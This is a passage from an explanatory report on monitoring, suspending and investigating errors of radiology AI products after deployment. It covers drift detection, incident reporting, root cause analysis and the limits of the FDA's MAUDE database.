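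Clinicians' ratings are a weaker source. In Montreal, clinicians rated only 14.9 percent of returned results, and Kadoury and colleagues found that clinicians reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than others. The share of ratings that were positive, 78.1 percent, is therefore not an estimate of accuracy.

### Monitoring without a diagnosis

A control chart can warn of some problems before anyone knows the diagnoses. It plots a count over time and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce, usually three standard deviations on either side of the average. For *n* scans a month and a usual flag rate of *f*, the limits are:

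*nf* ± 3 × √(*nf*(1 − *f*))

Suppose a small hospital does 250 head CTs a month, and its AI normally flags 9.25 percent of them, as in the first section's example. The hospital should expect about 23 flags a month, with limits of about 9 and 37. If the flag rate triples, the count rises to about 69, which would be easy to notice.

The chart is much worse at revealing missed disease. If 5 percent of these scans show a bleed and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 percent, the AI misses four bleeds in ten, but the count drops only from 23 to about 19 and the chart still looks normal. Real data also vary more than the formula assumes. Kelly and colleagues saw marked week-to-week changes in both AI and human results and warn that such variation makes drift hard to detect.

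A hospital can also track the images that go into the AI. The file headers show the scanner model, its software version and the patient's age, and a program can measure brightness or noise. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several tools for this, including CheXstray for medical images. A change in the images is a reason to retest the AI, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. After an update to ultrasound software, some of the breast cancer models in *The impact of updated imaging software* still performed well and others did not.

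Another method is to check a product's answers against those of several other models. In the preprint *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect brain bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 head CTs. The method needs no access to the product's inner workings and no diagnosis for the new scan.

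| | Product was right | Product was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed on 454 of the product's 592 errors, or 77 percent. All the models agreed on the other 138, which are 23 percent of the errors, though the investigators describe them as a small percentage of cases. Most of these 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeds, which are also hard for radiologists.

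Disagreement alone was a poor sign of error, because the product was right in 848 of the 1,302 cases with at least one dissenting model. Fang and colleagues therefore warned users about a negative result only when all five models disagreed with it. Even then, if 5 percent of scans showed a bleed, these warnings would be false alarms in 1.4 percent of cases and would improve accuracy by a relative 0.41 percent. The test set contained many more bleeds than most hospitals see. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but did not test this.

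### When the scanner or the software changes

The clearest documented failures followed changes outside the AI itself. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a commercial AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Recalibrating the AI's threshold cut the recall rate from 47.7 to 13.0 percent. With a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 women with screen-detected cancers and 47 of 138 women with interval cancers.

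Replacing a scanner can have a similar effect. When Kelly and colleagues tested Google's AI on stored mammograms, it recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one. The radiology department should therefore tell whoever runs the AI before upgrading a scanner. The AI can then run silently on that scanner for the first weeks after the upgrade.

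An update to the AI can change individual results while the totals stay almost the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography product on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. The share of mammograms with the top score of 10 rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent, a change most control charts would not flag.

| Mammograms with the top score | Old version | New version |
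|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer (3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version was better overall, but 11 cancers detected at screening lost their top score while 58 gained it. Among the interval cancers, 24 lost it and 23 gained it. In a screening program that gives a second reader only to mammograms scoring 10, the update would have taken the second reader away from some women with cancer. Before switching versions, a hospital should run both on the same stored scans and have a radiologist review every positive case the new version misses. The hospital can do this only if it learns of the update in time. Under the College's practice parameter, manufacturers should notify customers before deploying a new version.

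### What a small hospital can detect alone

Among 3,000 head CTs a year, a hospital can expect about 150 with a bleed if the prevalence is 5 percent, and 15 with a condition whose prevalence is 0.5 percent. The table shows roughly how long the hospital would need to monitor the AI system to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in its sensitivity, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. These estimates assume that the hospital eventually learns every true diagnosis, which is optimistic.

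| Fall in sensitivity | Positive cases needed | Time at 150 cases a year | Time at 15 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | About 70 | 5 to 6 months | 4 to 5 years |
| From 90% to 70% | About 20 | 7 weeks | 16 months |

Working alone, a small hospital can therefore detect missing results, mix-ups between patients, sudden changes in the flag rate and a severe loss of sensitivity for a common condition. It can't detect a moderate loss for a rare condition before the product has gone through several versions, and it has even less chance of noticing a problem confined to one scanner or to children. To find these problems, it has to pool cases with other hospitals. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* recommends regional networks that support small hospitals. Hospitals should still report the pooled results separately for each scanner model, because the Swiss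 program's flag rate averaged 18.6 percent overall but was 5.0 percent on the Philips machine.

### The American College of Radiology's programs

The American College of Radiology (2026) offers hospitals Assess-AI, a US registry that collects AI outputs and de-identified reports from participating sites. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the registry calculates how often these diagnoses agree with the AI's output. A hospital can compare its agreement rate with those of other sites using AI for the same purpose, and its staff can examine the disagreements locally. The College lists 12 uses, including brain bleeds, lung clots, pneumothorax and breast density, but not breast cancer detection.

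The College also runs ARCH-AI, which recognizes facilities that have a governance group, an inventory of their AI, local acceptance testing, monitoring and security controls. Radiology Business' undated *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in the College's program, but only four systems were fully live in the registry. ARCH-AI only offers recognition for now, but AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that a formal accreditation program is in development and that the College's council is expected to approve it in spring 2027.

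The College wrote the practice parameter with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). If the College followed its usual schedule, the parameter took effect on 1 October 2026. It is guidance with no legal force. It recommends monitoring but doesn't specify what result should make a hospital stop using a product. ARCH-AI asks sites to define their own "stop rules".

The College has published the registry's design, but apparently no results on error rates, drift or products that hospitals withdrew because of registry data. The registry also has the limitation described above, since it treats the radiologist's report as the reference. If radiologists across the country miss the same faint bleeds as a popular product, the national benchmark will not reveal those errors. The registry should be much better at showing when one hospital's results differ from those of other hospitals.

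### Who may switch the software off

Somebody has to be able to stop the software at night without waiting for a committee. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals set the limits that trigger action in advance and name the people responsible. The responses they suggest include restricting a product's use, suspending it, returning to an earlier version (a rollback) and withdrawing it. The following untested proposal applies their recommendations to the bleed detector.

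| Trigger | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| One result on the wrong patient | Radiologist on duty | Hide all AI output |
| No results for 30 minutes | Radiologist on duty or IT staff | Tell the emergency department that alerts have stopped |
| Flags outside the monthly limits | The department's AI lead | Return the affected scanner to silent mode |
| Two serious misses of the same kind | The department's AI lead | Search for similar scans and suspend use on them |
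| An update misses bleeds that the old version found | Governance group | Roll back to the old version |

Any radiologist should be able to suspend the software, but only the governance group should turn it back on, after a new test. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for tissue images, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and a rollback plan for every update. A rollback works only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the contract should require this. It also won't help if a scanner upgrade caused the problem, because the old version would analyse the same changed images. In that case the hospital needs a new threshold or has to leave the AI off for that scanner.

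When triage AI is switched off, urgent scans wait longer. In the earlier queue example, a radiologist on a busy shift finished the average scan with a bleed after about 16 minutes with triage and 60 minutes without it. During an outage, emergency doctors should phone the radiologist about patients they are worried about, and the department should call in a second radiologist if the list grows. A message on every reading screen should show when the AI stopped, so that nobody takes a missing alert for a negative result. Where the AI has replaced one of two readers, the program needs a person ready to take over that reading. Kelly and colleagues point out that it needs one anyway, for mammograms the AI can't process.

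The department also has to deal with scans the AI analysed before anyone noticed the fault. If the department's log records the time and software version of every result, staff can list the affected patients and reread their scans, starting with those whose treatment could still change. Without such a log, they may have to reread every scan the AI analysed since the last successful check.

A hospital should take as much care when permanently withdrawing an AI system as when installing it. Wards that rely on its alerts should know when the alerts will stop, and radiologists may need lighter lists for the first weeks afterwards. *Recognising Errors in Radiology AI Implementation* warns that patient data can remain inside a product after a hospital stops using it, and that the vendor may still have access. The hospital should copy the logs it needs to investigate past errors, then end that access.

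## Reporting and investigating AI errors inside a hospital

A hospital can use its AI logs to investigate an error only if someone notices the error and reports it. Hospitals have collected accident reports for decades, and most of the methods they use to learn from these reports also work for AI. But staff report only a small share of errors, and ordinary report forms leave out much of the information about the software that an investigator needs.

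### How few errors reach the reporting system

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded 266 cases in which hospital care harmed a Medicare patient. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether another 16 percent had been recorded. Hospitals were no more likely to have recorded severe events than temporary ones. In 46 percent of the missing cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

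Among 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals had investigated only 17 and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's earlier review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports captured only 14 percent of harm events. The newer review also counted events captured by other surveillance, such as checks of medical records, so the two figures don't show that staff now report more.

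Diagnostic errors seem especially likely to go unreported. AuntMinnie's *Study reveals radiology's hidden safety risks* describes an analysis of 22,285 safety reports, of which 719 concerned radiology. Only 5.8 percent of the radiology reports, or about 40 in 25 months, were about diagnostic accuracy, while 23 percent were about problems with drugs and contrast dye. In *The role of radiology in diagnostic error*, by comparison, nearly 60 percent of 1,325 malpractice claims against radiology concerned diagnosis. Claims overrepresent serious injuries, but timing probably explains part of the gap. Staff see a reaction to contrast dye within minutes, whereas a missed tumor may be discovered a year later at another hospital.

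Figures from a French company that reads emergency scans remotely give a rough idea of how many errors go unreported. Bergerot, Crombé and Gorincour (2025) report that the company's register gained 280 cases in four months, during which its radiologists read 142,995 examinations. In a sample of 100 cases, 39 events were mistakes in interpretation, which suggests about 110 in the full register. At the commonly quoted error rate of 3 percent, the radiologists would have made about 4,300 errors, roughly 40 for each one in the register. Many would have been trivial, and the 3 percent is uncertain, but a register this incomplete can't measure how often errors occur.

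AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, lists confusion about what to report and low reporting by physicians among the likely reasons events go unreported. When AI is involved in an event, staff may not know it. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors center at the US health system MedStar Health, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that users may blame the problem on something else. They may also miss the error. In simulations he describes, 75 percent of physicians overlooked an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient.

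### Near misses and blame

A near miss is an error that someone caught before it reached or harmed the patient. If a bleed detector fails to flag a thin bleed and the radiologist finds it anyway, the miss still shows the hospital a kind of bleed the detector can overlook. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a hospital that records them can find a detector's weaknesses sooner.

AI produces too many near misses for staff to write up each one. For every 10,000 head CTs, the bleed detector in the first section raised 475 false flags and missed 50 bleeds. The hospital can count the routine cases automatically from its log of disagreements, and ask for a written report only when the error is of a new kind or someone caught it by luck. One example of luck is a missed bleed that was found because the emergency doctor happened to look at the images herself.

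Staff also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, ranked unrecognized and unreported harm fifth among its concerns for 2026 and a culture of blame eighth. According to TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026), the nonprofit attributes underreporting partly to complicated reporting systems and partly to staff not feeling safe speaking up. In a blame-free culture, often called a just culture, hospitals treat honest mistakes as information about the system but still hold people responsible for reckless conduct.

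Not punishing radiologists for candid answers is especially important when investigating automation bias. A log can show that a radiologist spent 40 seconds on a scan, but only the radiologist can tell the hospital that they scrolled faster because the AI had marked nothing. If that answer leads to a disciplinary meeting, the next radiologist who misses a nodule will probably say only that they didn't see it.

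### Looking for weak points before an accident

The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. For a lung nodule on CT, the slices might be the quality of the scan, the AI, the radiologist, and a doctor who questions a report that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms.

With AI, a failure in one safeguard can make the next more likely to fail. In Taib's small eye-tracking study, for example, readers missed about twice as many of the cancers the AI had not marked when they read with AI as when they read without it. A hospital that assumes its safeguards fail independently could therefore badly underestimate the risk of error.

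A hospital can use failure mode and effects analysis to look for weaknesses before they cause an accident. A team lists everything that could go wrong and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The scores below are invented examples for a nodule detector.

| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
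|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software analyses the wrong set of images | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Result arrives after the radiologist has signed | 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| Software marks a blood vessel as a nodule | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |
| Result appears under another patient's name | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

The team would first address the use of the wrong set of images, because nothing on the screen would reveal that failure. But the method ranks a mix-up between patients last, below a harmless nuisance, even though a mix-up could lead to surgery on the wrong person. The scores are also guesses, and multiplying them makes the result look more precise than it is. A team should therefore require a safeguard for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

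### What an AI incident report should contain

Most incident forms ask for the date, the place and a description in the reporter's own words. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* cites an analysis of about 2,900 US incident reports that found major inconsistencies among them. A global model for such reports has existed since 2015, but it is only a guideline.

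The details of an AI error are easy to lose. The software may have been updated since the scan, and the viewer may not have stored the AI's marks. A radiologist who discovers a miss nine months later can't know what a colleague saw on the screen. The table shows what a report should record, using an invented case that the next part investigates.

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
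| Product, version and threshold | Nodule detector 4.2, marks scores of 50 or more | Whether an update or new setting came before the error |
| Input images | Series 3, 5 mm slices, scanner B | Whether the software received suitable images |
| Output as displayed | Screenshot reading "No nodules found" | What the reader saw, including the wording |
| Who saw it and when | Radiologist opened it at 14:02 and signed at 14:09 | Whether it could have influenced the report |
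| First human opinion | None recorded before the AI output | Whether the reader changed their mind |
| Final human opinion | "The lungs are clear" | What the treating doctor was told |
| Outcome | 17 mm tumor on CT nine months later | How much harm the delay may have caused |

The software can fill in the first four rows from its log, so the person reporting has to add only the opinions and the outcome. A draft from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026) has similar fields for the product, its version, its output and what the radiologist did. It also covers whether the output appeared clearly and at the right point in the workflow. But it has no separate field for the images that the software analysed or for when anyone saw the result, and the case in the table would be hard to solve without those details.

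Some health systems have begun marking AI-related events in their existing reporting systems. Duke Health in North Carolina, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag that staff can set when AI was involved in a safety event. Clinicians who understand AI then help review the event, and complaints that don't concern safety go to a separate inbox. MedStar has a similar option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because users often don't connect the problem with the AI.

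Neither flag is in the imaging software. A button beside the scan could attach the images and the AI output automatically, which a form in another program can't easily do. Linking a reporting tool to imaging software is technically feasible. *Implementation of a Point-of-Care Radiologist-Technologist Communication Tool in a Quality Assurance Program* (Ong, Elnajjar and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that radiologists opened directly from the image archive to report problems with MRI scans.

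A "reject AI" button helps only if someone reads the reports it collects. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* covers a European radiology congress where speakers discussed what should happen after a radiologist clicks "reject AI". One speaker, Morozov, recommended a governance committee with the power to analyse the reports and withdraw products. A monthly count would be enough for most rejections, but a person should review each case in which the error affected care or nearly did.

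### Investigating a missed lung nodule

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man has a chest CT for a cough. The AI displays "No nodules found" and the radiologist reports clear lungs. Nine months later, another CT shows a 17 mm tumor. A second radiologist reviews the first scan and sees an 8 mm nodule beside a blood vessel.

The hospital first makes sure that the patient and their doctor are told about the error. In DI Europe's *Radiology errors in focus* (2026), Mathias Prokop, a radiologist in the Netherlands, advises against speculating about unconfirmed causes. If the error was a missed nodule, for example, staff can tell the patient that it was visible on an earlier scan, but not yet that the AI or the radiologist was to blame.

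Nobody can be certain whether the radiologist would have found the tumor without AI, because the radiologist has already seen the AI output. The second radiologist is also a poor judge because they knew where the tumor grew. A fairer test is to mix the old scan with 20 others and give them to radiologists who don't know the case. Ten read the scans without AI, and another ten read them with the AI's original message beside the old scan.

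Suppose seven of the ten radiologists find the nodule without AI and four of the ten find it with the message. The nodule was visible to most radiologists, so the miss meets the Royal College of Radiologists' definition of an error. If reasonable radiologists could have disagreed, the College would call it a discrepancy. The gap between seven and four is consistent with automation bias, but with so few readers it could easily be due to chance. The radiologist might also have missed the nodule without AI. According to DI Europe, about two-thirds of radiologists' errors involve overlooking a visible finding.

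A small hospital won't have 20 radiologists to spare. Three readers from a partner hospital could still show whether the nodule was obvious or very faint, but they couldn't measure the AI's effect.

**Did the system work as specified?** The vendor's instructions require slices no thicker than 2 mm, but according to the log, the software received 5 mm slices. An 8 mm nodule appears on only one or two slices of that thickness and can look like part of a vessel. When the investigators run the same version on the 1 mm slices from the same scan, it marks the nodule with a score of 81, so it could have found the nodule if it had received thin enough slices.

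The answer would be less clear if the software had received the thin slices and still marked nothing. A product with 90 percent sensitivity misses one nodule in ten even when it works as specified. A single miss therefore doesn't prove the model is faulty, so the hospital would have to look for similar misses, such as other nodules beside vessels.

In a root cause analysis, investigators keep asking why each thing happened until they reach a cause the hospital can change. The software received thick slices because a routing rule selected images by series name, and the CT team had renamed the thin series in January. Nobody noticed because the software accepted thick slices and displayed its usual message. Nobody retested the software because the hospital's procedure for changing scan settings didn't mention AI.

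Investigations often end by reminding staff to be more careful. HHS OIG found that hospitals' improvements after harm events included staff training and closer monitoring. Training wouldn't have helped here, because the radiologist couldn't tell which slices the software had analysed. It would be better to make the software reject thick slices and display "Not analysed", and to require the CT team to tell the AI lead before changing the name or thickness of a series.

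The investigators then look for other affected patients, since the same fault affected every chest CT after the change in January. Suppose the log lists 640 scans. The hospital can run the software on the thin slices of all 640 and have a radiologist check any new marks. If this finds four more people with nodules that need follow-up, it will have done more good than studying one radiologist's attention could.

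### Sorting the event by cause

The answers determine who has to act. The table shows how different evidence would have classified the same missed nodule.

| What the investigators find | Cause | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| The software received suitable images and repeatedly misses nodules beside vessels | Model | Vendor, while the hospital warns readers or suspends use |
| The software received the wrong slices | Integration | IT staff and the CT team |
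| The radiologist relied on a tool that wasn't designed to find nodules | Use | Radiology department |
| The procedure for changing scan settings left out AI, or the radiologist had an unmanageable list | Organization | Hospital management |

An event can have several causes. The missed nodule was an integration error that an organizational gap allowed, and automation bias may also have contributed. Investigators should record all three, marking automation bias as possible but unproven. If the form allows only one cause, they will probably enter "radiologist error" because the radiologist signed the report.

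Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest dividing the number of harms and near misses by how often the hospital used the product. Five missed nodules in 500 scans are a much stronger warning than five in 50,000. But since most errors go unreported, the rate will also rise when staff become more willing to report, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Scored peer review and peer learning

Departments have traditionally checked radiologists through scored peer review of a sample of their reports, as in the RADPEER system described earlier. These scores are often an unreliable measure of a radiologist's accuracy. A radiologist with a true error rate of 3 percent could, by chance, have no errors in 100 reviewed scans one year and six the next. Colleagues may also be reluctant to give bad scores, and a score for the signed report doesn't show how the AI influenced the report.

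In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases without scoring them, and the group discusses why each error happened and how to avoid it. This suits AI errors well because radiologists can explain how the AI's mark, or the lack of one, affected their reading. However, they choose cases for their teaching value, so a department needs a separate process to calculate an error rate or identify a radiologist whose work is unsafe.

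The Royal College of Radiologists' draft, which is out for consultation, fully adopts peer learning. British departments would hold at least six meetings a year, with 45 minutes of protected discussion recommended for each. Everyone who reports scans would attend at least half of the meetings and submit at least one case a year. Nobody would record the meetings, score the errors or identify the people involved. The draft calls for a "firewall" between the meetings and any investigation or complaint, and the person who leads the meetings could not also be in charge of governance.

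The draft sorts AI events into seven types: an AI miss, an AI false positive, a finding the AI caught after the radiologist missed it, an appropriate override, an inappropriate override, an automation bias event, and a workflow or integration issue. The missed nodule could fit three of these (AI miss, automation bias and integration), so departments that want to compare counts will need to allow more than one type per event. Each use of AI would have a designated lead, who would review the cases at least quarterly and could suggest suspending the product. Departments would also send cases to a searchable national library.

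Parts of the AI guidance are hard to reconcile with the firewall. Under the guidance, the AI lead should report significant errors by radiologists who overruled the AI, and may send findings to the governance group. A radiologist could reasonably worry that a case submitted for teaching would reach that group. The final version should explain how the teaching and governance routes stay separate. The guidance also doesn't yet specifically cover generative AI, such as software that drafts reports.

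A hospital needs both an investigation and a learning meeting. In the nodule example, investigators need names, times and the original images to find the routing fault, while staff at the learning meeting need only an anonymised scan and the message that appeared beside it. The draft cites research on psychological safety and on the distress that errors cause clinicians, but no trial showing that such meetings reduce missed diagnoses.

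### The French grading grid

Investigators may also want to grade how serious an event was. French hospitals use a general five-grade scale from the national health authority, HAS, which runs from minor consequences (G1) to death or permanent disability (G5). Bergerot and colleagues developed AE-RADS, a 90-item decision tree for radiology. The user chooses the source of the event, then its type, then its effect on the patient.

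Four readers graded 100 cases with both systems. They agreed with the experts in 63 to 81 percent of cases using AE-RADS, compared with 25 to 47 percent using the HAS scale. The higher agreement may not mean that AE-RADS is an improvement, because the experts had put 94 of the 100 cases in G1 under AE-RADS, compared with 24 under the HAS scale. Someone who graded every case G1 under AE-RADS would have agreed with the experts 94 percent of the time, more often than any of the four readers did. The readers' agreement with each other on severity was almost the same under both systems (0.519 and 0.506, where 1 is perfect).

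AE-RADS is more convincing as a way to sort events. The readers agreed closely on the source (0.83) and type (0.86), which the HAS scale doesn't record, and they needed only about a minute more per case. All the cases came from one company, in which several investigators hold stock or options, and nobody outside the company has validated the AE-RADS grid.

The grid is poorly suited to AI errors. Its only AI item is for a radiologist's error that AI corrected. In the paper's example, the first radiologist reported no injuries in a patient who had fallen, and the AI found no rib fractures. A second radiologist then found a fracture. The reviewers classified the event as a diagnostic mistake by the radiologist with no effect on the patient, and the AI's miss doesn't appear in the classification. The grid's technology branch covers failed transfers and network outages, but not software that analyses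 the wrong images. Adding AI as a source, with the Royal College's seven types below it, would fix much of this.

Any grade based on harm to the patient can also understate a fault that will recur. If someone had found the routing error in the nodule case before it harmed anyone, the event would have been a G1, even though hundreds of patients were at risk.

### Sharing reports beyond the hospital

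One hospital may see a particular AI fault only once, so its staff need to learn about cases at other hospitals. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about their experience with AI in the past year. Thirty-one percent had encountered an output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

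These are percentages of respondents, so they don't measure how often the software is wrong. A respondent who saw one bad output counts the same as one who saw a hundred. ECRI asked respondents what they believed and did not report checking the outputs. The results are also weak evidence about radiology, because the tools respondents encountered most often were programs that write notes from doctor-patient conversations. The most informative figure may be the 35 percent who were unsure, since many of these people are responsible for knowing the answer.

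In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to include AI errors and near misses. The network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, and AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* confirms that it covers AI used in radiology. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue a hazard report if they identify a safety risk. Like any voluntary system, the network will miss most errors, but even two similar reports about the same software version could alert other hospitals to a fault.

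American hospitals can also share safety reports through a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally certified body that collects and analyses them from many providers. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run one that has gathered more than 8 million reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain the analyses that a hospital prepares for a PSO, or use them in a malpractice case. This protection makes it easier for radiologists to tell investigators that they relied on the AI.

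The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record, so a lawyer could still obtain the scan, the signed report and probably any AI output stored with them. The hospital must also still send the authorities any reports the law requires. ECRI promises confidentiality, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a report to its Problem Reporting Network has the same legal protection as one to a PSO. The protection depends partly on why and how the hospital collected the information, so the hospital should set up its arrangement with a PSO before it has an error to investigate.

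## What regulators require and what their databases show

A hospital that shares an error confidentially with ECRI or a patient safety organization may still be legally required to report it. In the United States, these reports go to the FDA, which publishes them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Researchers have searched MAUDE for evidence of how often medical AI fails, but it contains almost nothing about AI that reads scans.

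### Who must report a device problem in the United States

The duty applies to manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and outpatient imaging centers. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the federal rules for manufacturers. Hospitals have a narrower duty under the same regulation.

| Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
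|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| Hospital or imaging center | A death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or a serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |
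| Individual clinician or patient | Any problem, voluntarily | None |

Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If a bleed detector misses a bleed but the radiologist finds it, the manufacturer might have to report the miss but will probably never hear about it.

### Why a missed finding rarely counts as a malfunction

A device malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended. A cracked implant meets that definition, but a missed bleed may not. The bleed detector in the first section's example misses 50 of 500 bleeds while working as specified. If an update lowered its sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent, it would miss 150. The software would then clearly be faulty, but no single scan would prove it, because nobody could tell which 100 of the 150 misses the update caused.

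Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If software gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient doesn't have it, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be free of the disease. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the software is overestimating the risk. A system that collects reports about individual patients can't detect this kind of failure.

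The consultancy Hardian Health argues in *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* that reporting a missed cancer should surely be mandatory, because the patient could be seriously harmed. The law partly supports this view. A manufacturer must report a serious injury if its device may have contributed to it, including through poor design, labeling or user error, so an injury can be reportable even if the software met its specification. But the radiologist had the whole scan to look at, so it's hard to tell whether the software contributed to the miss. The injury may also come to light a year later at a hospital that doesn't know AI analyzed the first scan.

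### What MAUDE contains

Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and 943 reports linked to them. The table groups the reports by type of device.

| Type of device | Reports |
|---|---|
| Identification of microbes in laboratory cultures | 319 |
| Blood glucose monitor used with a phone app | 275 |
| Simulation of blood flow in the heart's arteries | 101 |
| Radiation treatment planning | 48 |
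| General processing of radiology images | 11 |
| Radiology triage | 2 |
| 14 other types | 187 |

The reports are heavily concentrated in a few device types. By the paper's own counts, the four most-reported types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 percent. This doesn't fit its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent. The two most-reported types have nothing to do with radiology.

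Some of the 14 other types are scanners with AI built in. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices (24.7 percent) are regulated as ultrasound, CT, MRI, nuclear medicine or X-ray systems. The AI in these machines typically reduces image noise or positions the patient, and doesn't produce a separate diagnosis. A report about an MRI scanner on the list could therefore concern a skin burn unrelated to AI.

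The reports also omit much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 recorded the type of location where the event happened, although this field is also empty in 90.1 percent of reports on medical devices generally. The event date was missing from 32 percent of the AI reports, compared with 21.9 percent overall, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent, compared with 12.7 percent overall.

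The categories can also be misleading. Manufacturers classified 91 percent of the events as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and the relatives who called the company did not blame the device. In a case closer to radiology, a patient had a negative result from software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterization. The manufacturer reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category for this reason. A hospital might disagree, because the product gave a false negative regardless of who made the mistake.

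Lyell and colleagues (2023) individually reviewed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16 percent described harm to a patient, 9 percent described consequences for the delivery of care and only 4 percent described near misses. Near misses are far more common than injuries in a hospital, so MAUDE must be missing most of them. Babic and colleagues add that user errors were particularly likely to cause harm in Lyell and colleagues' analysis.

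Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports on AI devices to see whether AI had played any part in the events described. They judged that it might have in about a quarter of the reports. Another third contained too little information to tell.

An investigator would also want to know which software version was running. Nearly half of the radiology devices in the 2026 analysis mentioned in the first section had received version updates, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that update records are incompletely linked to records of later safety events. Without that link, an investigator can't distinguish misses that cluster after an update from misses spread over several years and versions.

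### Why few reports do not mean few errors

Hardian Health searched MAUDE and the FDA's recall records for stand-alone AI software. It found no reports or recalls for ten product types covering 244 authorized devices. The devices included 83 triage products, 32 that detect or diagnose suspected cancer, and 9 that detect fractures.

The claim of zero reports is slightly too strong. Babic and colleagues found two reports on triage products, and Hardian Health's own list of products with reports includes software for diagnosing breast MRI. The 244 products also include 18 for endoscopy and 44 for planning radiation treatment, so not all of them read images. Still, having two reports rather than none makes little difference for products that analyse scans every day.

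A rough calculation shows how many errors there could be. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same bleed detector, and each does 3,000 head CTs a year, 5 percent of which show a bleed. At 90 percent sensitivity, the detector misses 15 bleeds per hospital, or 1,500 a year in total. If radiologists also miss one in ten of these, 150 patients a year have a bleed that both miss. Many of these bleeds would be small and heal without treatment, but two reports in 14 years, for all triage products together, can't be a realistic count of serious misses.

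Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, the products never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favors the third, which is supported by the evidence in the previous section that staff leave most harm out of their own hospital's reporting system, even though that system is much easier to reach than the FDA's. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list reasons for underreporting that apply to medical devices generally: people don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting isn't customary. They expected reporting to be particularly low for indirect harm, and AI in radiology usually causes harm indirectly, through someone else's decision.

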